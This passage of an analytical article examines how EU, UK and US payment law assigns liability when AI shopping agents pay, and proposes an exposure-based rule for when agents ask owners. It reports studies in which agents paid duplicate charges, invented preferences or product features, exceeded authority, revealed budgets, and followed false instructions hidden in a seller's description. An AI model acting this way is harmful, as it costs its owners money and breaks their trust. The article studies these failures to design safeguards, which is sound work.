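The delay protects owners when their agent makes a mistake or an attacker uses it to pressure them. The agent cannot raise the limit by itself, and the bank must notify the owner when someone requests an increase and when the delay ends. But owners who find the delay inconvenient may opt out or set a high limit at the start. An agent could reduce the inconvenience by including the delivery cost in its first estimate.

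These rules apply to limits in the contract between a customer and a payment provider. A limit that exists only in an agent's app or a signed mandate probably falls outside them, so the agent's owner might be able to raise it with a single tap. The customer's right to set limits applies to each means of payment and each payment instrument, such as a card. Under the European Parliament text, a token that stands in for a card is not a separate payment instrument, so an owner may have no right to make the bank set a separate limit for an agent's token.

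The PSR text also requires SCA when a customer remotely orders a tokenised payment instrument. Schemes that issue a new token for each purchase could therefore need SCA every time, if the customer counts as "ordering" every token rather than only the first.

### Where the legal readings differ

In every interpretation published so far, an agent can have authority to pay. The interpretations differ on whether an early check can cover later purchases and on who pays for a mistake.

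| Reading | Early SCA for later purchases | Loss when the agent goes beyond its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Wessing | Difficult, because SCA methods are tied to a person | Generally falls on the provider that enabled the agent |
| Pinsent Masons | Possible through sign-up checks or tokens | No guidance |
| Freshfields | Tokens are a practical option, but the rules do not foresee them | Open, perhaps similar to refunds for scams |
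| Ashurst | Tokens may help, and exemptions cover some cases | Unclear |
| Sartor and Orban | Incompatible with strict dynamic linking, so other routes are needed | No view on agents specifically |

Taylor Wessing gives the clearest answer on losses, but it leaves open what happens when the provider that "enables" the agent is not the issuer. If an independent app uses the owner's card, the issuer would normally have to refund an unauthorised payment first and then try to recover the money from the app's maker. Pinsent Masons recommends contracts that specify when an agent is acting for the customer and how the firms share losses.

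For bank transfers, the answer could depend on whether the agent's maker is a payment initiation service. Under the PSR text, the bank is not allowed to verify the consent a customer gave to such a service, so it could not check the owner's €250 limit. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank would refund the owner and then claim the money from the service if the service was liable. The service would have to prove that its part of the process worked properly.

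The European Forum for Innovation Facilitators' *Summary of Conclusions* (2026) describes a February meeting where EU authorities discussed who should be responsible when agents act for users. It records no agreed answer.

### British and American rules

British authorities have so far mostly asked questions, as the Treasury did in its 2026 consultation. A joint forum of four UK regulators, including the FCA, has also called for views on agents. Ashurst says the FCA has reaffirmed that it will rely on existing law to regulate AI in finance. According to Freshfields, Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended that the FCA publish guidance on who is accountable for harm caused through AI.

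In the meantime, British providers must apply payment rules derived from PSD2 and the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Freshfields suggests that this duty might require providers to support agents that customers want to use, but might sometimes require them to block agents that expose customers to too much risk.

Freshfields also looks to Britain's refund scheme for scams in which the victim makes the transfer. The victim's payment provider must usually refund the victim, up to £85,000, and the provider that received the money covers half. The scheme is an imperfect model for agent mistakes because the money in a scam goes to a criminal, whereas a shop that sent the shoes the agent ordered has done nothing wrong, and neither has its bank.

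In the US, by contrast, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It generally does not treat a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it access to the account. The official commentary applies this rule even when that person exceeds the authority they were given. The consumer remains fully liable until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

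If the rule applies to AI agents, an American who gave an agent debit card details and a $150 limit could have to pay for $199 shoes. The rule was written for people such as relatives and co-workers. An agent is not a "person" under Regulation E, but the company that runs it could be. If the bank had a record of the $150 limit, the consumer could argue that the bank knew the agent had no authority to spend more. That argument would be less convincing if only the agent's app had recorded the limit.

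Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to think someone may act for them. Registering an agent with the issuer may create that impression, and a cardholder who keeps what the agent buys has received a benefit.

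### Three disputes over the €199 shoes

The table gives the most likely outcome for a $199 purchase in the US if the owner complains promptly. It excludes voluntary refunds.

| What happened | Who probably pays in the EU and UK | Who probably pays in the US |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the agent | Payment provider | Payment provider, apart from up to $50 |
| The agent bought size 24, within the €250 limit | Shop refunds a return, owner may pay postage | Owner, unless the shop accepts a return |
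| The agent paid €199 against a limit of €150 | Payment provider first, perhaps the agent's maker later | Owner for a debit card, uncertain for a credit card |

In the first dispute, a thief picks up the owner's unlocked phone and tells the agent to buy the shoes. The owner's earlier SCA check and the €250 limit do not show that the owner consented to the thief's purchase. Under PSD2, a customer can owe up to €50 if a payment instrument is lost or stolen, or the full amount if the customer was grossly negligent. The customer is normally not liable if the provider did not require SCA, but the provider might argue that it met this requirement when the owner set the limit. That argument is weak under dynamic linking because the earlier check was not tied to €199 or to this shop.

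An American debit card holder's liability for a theft can rise from $50 to $500 if they know about it but wait more than two business days to report it. If the person misusing the agent were a flatmate whom the owner had allowed to use it, the purchases could count as authorised under Regulation E until the owner told the bank to stop them.

The size 24 shoes are the least settled case in Europe. Under Taylor Wessing's reading, the payment provider would have to refund them, but under PSD2's definition of a payment, the owner appears to have authorised the transfer. The owner may not need to settle this, because EU and UK consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. If return postage is €8, only that amount would remain in dispute, rather than €199. The right has exceptions, including made-to-order goods and hotel bookings for specific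 dates. For those, the owner would have to rely on Taylor Wessing's reading or claim against the agent's maker, whose terms may exclude the loss.

US federal law gives online shoppers no general right to change their minds. The card issuer would probably treat the payment as authorised, because the agent had permission to spend that much and the shop sent what the agent ordered. The owner would depend on the shop's returns policy or on a promise from the agent's maker.

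In the third dispute, the agent ignores a €150 limit and pays €199. An EU or UK owner has a stronger case here than when the agent buys the wrong size, because the amount is part of the payment itself. If the payment is unauthorised, the provider must refund the full €199, not just the €49 above the limit, and the owner would normally have to return the shoes. But Ashurst and Freshfields consider it an open question who is liable when an agent exceeds a limit. A provider could argue that it never knew about the limit because only the agent's app had recorded it.

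That defence would fail if the limit were in the provider's own contract with the customer. Once the PSR applies, a provider would have to refuse a €199 payment that breached such a limit. An owner who wants both protection and a strong claim to a refund should therefore set the limit with the bank as well as in the agent's app, even though raising the bank's limit will take longer.

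## When the price understates what is at stake

A bank's spending limit stops payments that are too large, but an agent can also do harm with small ones. The €62.50 threshold calculated earlier assumes that half the price of a wrong purchase is lost. The table applies that threshold to four invented purchases whose price is a poor guide to the possible loss.

| Purchase | What could go wrong | With a €62.50 threshold |
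|---|---|---|
| €1 trial of a fitness app | It turns into a yearly contract for €180 | Bought |
| €39 non-refundable train ticket | It is for the wrong day, and a new ticket at the station costs €90 | Bought |
| €9 of diabetes test strips | The parcel goes to the office, and colleagues learn of a condition the buyer had kept private | Bought |
| €600 weekly order for a small café, identical to the last twenty | The café is closed for a holiday that week | Agent asks |

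The agent asks only about the order its owner knows best.

### Why the amount works for banks

Banks can use the amount of a payment as a stand-in for harm because of four premises about fraud:

- the loss is roughly the sum paid;
- the payer can often get the money back;
- someone other than the payer usually bears the loss;
- the bank measures its fraud rate over many payments.

The first premise holds for a thief who spends €30 with a stolen card number, but not for the fitness app. At the earlier 2% chance of a mistake, with an owner who catches 80% of mistakes, asking about a €1 purchase saves less than 2 cents. Asking about a €180 contract saves €2.88, well above the interruption's 50-cent cost. The saving is probably larger, since someone who asked for a trial may well not want the contract.

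In the test strip example, the loss has no obvious monetary value. On the same assumptions, asking is worthwhile if the buyer would pay more than €31.25 to keep the condition private, as many people would. But the prompt needs care, because a message on a shared tablet could also reveal the condition.

Even the price may be incomplete when the agent decides. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to display the total price, but it lets them add government charges later in the checkout. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well shops' websites serve agents, points out that a page can comply with this rule and still leave an agent unable to check whether a purchase fits its budget.

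Recovery is also less dependable. A shop can take back shoes, but the ticket is nonrefundable, and a refund does not restore privacy. The owner must also notice the mistake in time. A payment to an unknown shop stands out on a card statement, but an agent's mistaken purchase may come from the usual shop at a plausible price.

When an agent stays within its limit, the owner often bears the loss. A bank that loses €180 on one payment in a thousand can treat the average loss of 18 cents per payment as a running cost, but the owner of the unwanted fitness contract loses the full €180.

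### One fault in many households

The fourth premise, that a rate measured over many payments is a good guide to the next one, depends on mistakes being largely independent. Suppose 100,000 households use the same agent, which makes one €20 purchase a week for each household, with a 2% chance of a mistake each time. If the mistakes are independent, there will be about 2,000 a week, rarely fewer than 1,900 or more than 2,100.

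Suppose the mistakes come from a fault in the underlying model that has a 2% chance of appearing in any week and affects every household when it does. The long-run average is still 2,000 mistakes a week, but most weeks have none, and a week with the fault has 100,000, worth €2 million. Since each purchase is below €62.50, no household gets a prompt.

A good record is weak evidence against such a fault. If the chance of a fault is 2% a week, an agent has about a 77% chance (0.98^13) of going thirteen weeks without one. It could therefore earn a higher threshold after a perfect quarter and fail everywhere the following week.

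Real faults will usually fall between these extremes, but some test results look like the second one. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) covers payment tasks in which sellers sometimes tried to charge twice for the same data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again on all nine such requests, while Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine. Nine requests is a small sample, but the result suggests a consistent tendency more than occasional bad luck.

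A model update can also change many agents' behaviour at once. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) compared a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release on the same shopping pages. The preview favoured products in the bottom row, while the release favoured those in the top row.

Fraud can come in waves too, for example after thieves steal card numbers from a large shop. A bank sees payments from many customers, so it can spot the pattern and block payments that fit it. The maker of an agent is best placed to do the same for agents. It could pause purchases when thousands of agents suddenly order the same item, or release each new model to 1% of households first. In the example, the 1% release would reduce the cost of the bad week from €2 million to €20,000.

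### Mistakes that the price does not reveal

In experiments, shopping agents make many mistakes that have little to do with the amount spent. *Shopping Companion* (2026) analyzes 69 shopping tasks that GPT-5 failed. In 27, the model relied on product features it had not confirmed, such as "pet-safe", typically guessing them from the product's title. In seven, it invented a preference the shopper did not have.

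Agents can also buy too much. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) compared each agent's final basket with a target list. Qwen3.5-35B met the shopper's goal most often, in 66% of tasks, but about 11% of what it put in baskets was not on the list. A few extra items would not bring a €28 grocery order near a €62.50 threshold.

In December 2025, agents traded real goods without asking their owners to confirm the deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market in which Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents with $100 each then made the deals. In the market whose deals Anthropic honoured, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. The purchase fitted his tastes, but a confirmation prompt would probably have stopped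 it.

Ranking and sales text influence what agents choose within a spending limit. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that displayed eight products at a time and randomly varied their position, price, ratings and badges. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the effect.

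A badge reading "Overall Pick" had a large effect on all three models:

| Model | Chance of choosing a product, without and with the badge | Price increase that the badge offset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% → 24.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% → 19.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% → 42.6% | 138% |

On these estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 would be about as likely to choose a pair of shoes for €249 with the badge as the same pair for €130 without it. Both prices are within a €250 cap. Telling the models to prioritise price reduced the badge's influence.

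Sellers can also write product descriptions to influence what the agent buys. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description and changed nothing else about the product, its share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, by as much as 23.6 percentage points.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where customers' agents ordered from restaurants' agents or hired contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never waited for a third. False instructions hidden in a restaurant's description diverted payments from GPT-4o and some smaller models but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

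Today's best models are newer than the ones in these experiments, and they make few mistakes with payments. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks, and none made a payment or budget error. But a user may have a cheaper model such as GPT-6 Luna, which passed only two of the 26 tasks in which someone tried to exploit the agent, while GPT-6 Astra passed all of them.

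Simple checks would help the weaker models. Repeat charges and charges above the seller's listed prices made up 112 of the 141 recorded cases in which a model fell for a scam. Ordinary software can catch both by comparing each charge with past receipts and the listed price.

### Whether sellers price up to the cap

A seller that learns an agent's cap might raise its price to match. In bargaining theory, whether the seller can get that price depends on who can make offers and on the buyer's alternatives. Suppose a pair of shoes costs the shop €120 and the agent can pay up to €250, which is also the most its owner thinks the shoes are worth. Any price between those two amounts leaves both sides better off.

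If the shop knows the cap and can make one final offer, it should ask for just under €250. The mathematician John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which assumes equal bargaining power, instead gives €185, the price p that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, (250 − p)(p − 120). Raising the cap to €300 adds €50 to the final-offer price and €25 to the Nash price. But if another shop sells the same shoes for €199, the agent can refuse to pay more than that in either case.

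AI agents do not always bargain this way. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten models negotiate against copies of themselves. The researchers told both agents the seller's cost and the buyer's maximum in some negotiations, and in others told them only whether any price would benefit both sides.

When there was time for only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 68.8% of the available gain without the exact figures and 97.3% with them. For the shoes, those shares would mean prices of about €209 and €246. The higher price is close to what theory predicts for a final offer.

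Longer negotiations reduced the advantage for some models. With six messages and exact figures, GPT-5.1 sellers who went first took 74.5% of the gain. Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gain almost equally. Unlike in the case of a leaked cap, the buyer in these tests also knew the seller's cost.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine older models on real products, including electronics and cars. The buyers' budgets ranged from below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price. The buyers had instructions not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them when the seller asked. Some sellers then based their offers on the budget, and some buyers accepted prices above the listed price. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

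Buyers with the smallest budgets also got discounts almost nine percentage points larger than buyers with the largest budgets. Part of this gap follows from the budgets themselves, because an agent that cannot pay more than the wholesale price can only complete deals at a steep discount. The gap therefore does not show that sellers charged richer buyers nine points more.

A disclosed cap does not always set the price. In Anthropic's market, one agent advertised for a bicycle and said it could spend up to $100. A seller's agent offered a broken folding bike for about $75, and they settled on $65.

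Hiding the customer's spending limit may not be enough, either. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 shop for headphones on behalf of invented customers. Some agents received a description of the customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget, and others received a confidential dollar limit. Another copy of the model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

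An extra $100 in the customer's assigned maximum raised the estimate by about $100 when the agents shopped in character from a description, but by only $21 when they knew the maximum and had to keep it secret. The headphones had fixed prices with a discount of at most 10%, so the experiment shows that a seller could infer the maximum, but not that it would charge more.

The risk that a merchant will raise its price to the buyer's spending limit is greater when agents haggle than when a shop shows everyone the same price. AP2 keeps the limit from the merchant until it has named a price, but the merchant can still learn from what the agent says in conversation. Comparing offers from several shops protects the buyer whether prices are negotiated or fixed.

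### A cheaper quote from the wrong supplier

An agent can also stay within its limit, get a good price and still buy something it had no authority to buy. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the company's agent finds a cheaper quote from another seller and uses the corporate card to buy there, the purchase falls outside the approval.

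Suppose the renewal costs €4,800 and the other seller charges €4,100, both under the card's €5,000 limit. Under a check on the amount alone, the second purchase looks better. But the company may have chosen the first supplier after reviewing its security and agreeing how it would handle customer data. Switching to save €700 could mean sending that data to a firm the company hasn't reviewed.

PYMNTS reports that 57% of surveyed chief financial officers require two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments. In a separate study, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for large or otherwise risky payments. A cheap order from a new supplier could go through without such a check unless the firm treats the change of supplier as a risk in itself.

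### What banks check besides the amount

Banks have long considered more than the amount. In transaction risk analysis, they also check the payer's habits and the payee's location. Two other exemptions in the European Commission's regulation have no maximum amount, because one depends on whom the customer is paying and the other on whether the payment repeats.

If a customer has put a wholesaler on their list of trusted payees, a €600 payment to it can go through without SCA, while a €31 payment to a new shop needs SCA or another exemption. In effect, the bank checks a payee once, when the customer adds it to the list.

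Article 14, which covers repeated identical payments, has no minimum amount. Read literally, it requires SCA when a customer sets up a €5 monthly subscription, even though a single €5 payment could be exempt. This is the closest the exemptions come to accounting for a future commitment.

The €1 trial does not fit Article 14, because the later charge is €180. The shop would probably collect that charge as a merchant-initiated payment under an agreement made at the start. The customer might pass SCA when making that agreement, but on a screen that shows only €1.

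Both exemptions carry over to agents reasonably well, with two weaknesses. A trusted payee may sell many things, and a user who trusts a supermarket for milk may not want a television from it. The same amount can also pay for different goods, as when an agent replaces one €28 basket with another.

Repetition is also weak evidence if nobody has looked at the earlier purchases. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates online shops run by agents, in which some suppliers inflate prices or deliver too little. Of 1,141 agreements with these dishonest suppliers, 943 involved an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. No message identified which supplier had sent a bad delivery, so the agent kept ordering.

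### A rule for when to ask

A better rule would combine the amount with the payee, repetition, refundability and future commitment. It can start with the user's exposure, the money at risk if the purchase is wrong:

exposure = total price − the refund the user can count on + future payments the user cannot cancel.

The agent asks for confirmation when the exposure exceeds a threshold that depends on how likely a mistake is. The table assumes, as before, that each interruption costs 50 cents and that the owner catches 80% of mistakes. The chances of a mistake are illustrative.

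| Kind of purchase | Chance of a mistake | Ask if the exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of an order the owner has reviewed | 0.2% | €312.50 |
| Different order from a payee the owner has approved | 2% | €31.25 |
| First order from a new payee | 10% | €6.25 |

An exact repeat has the same payee, items, price and delivery address. For the café, suppose the wholesaler takes back unopened goods at half price. The rule then gives these results:

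| Purchase | Exposure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 trial from a new app | €181 | €6.25 | Agent asks |
| €39 ticket from the usual railway | €39 | €31.25 | Agent asks |
| €9 test strips from the usual pharmacy | €9 | €31.25 | Bought |
| €600 repeat order for the café | €300 | €312.50 | Bought |

The rule works well for the trial, as long as the prompt shows the full €181. It would also catch the business agent's change of supplier, because the new seller is not an approved payee.

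The ticket is a narrower success, because a €25 ticket from the same railway would go through without a prompt even though a replacement would still cost €90. The agent could add the replacement cost to the exposure. Or it could compare the date with the owner's calendar, which would prevent the mistake without a prompt.

The café's result is close too. If the wholesaler gave no refunds, the exposure would be €600 and the agent would ask every week. The 0.2% is also a guess, since twenty orders without a mistake show only that the error rate is probably below about 15%. An exact repeat leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, which is a better reason for confidence. The remaining risk is that the café's needs have changed. A running counter could require a confirmation every tenth order, or the agent could announce each order a day ahead and let the owner cancel it.

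The spending threshold misses the test strips because the harm their purchase could cause is not financial. Lowering the threshold to €8 would catch them, but the agent would then also ask about most of the household's other small purchases. A better rule would let the owner list sensitive categories, such as health, and have the agent ask about purchases in those categories at any price. The request would appear on the owner's own phone and show the delivery address.

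The rule depends on accurate information. Agents sometimes guess product details from a title, and they could guess refund terms in the same way, so ordinary software should take the refund and contract terms from the shop's own data. If the refund terms are missing, the software should assume there is no refund. If the contract length or final total is missing, the agent should ask the user.
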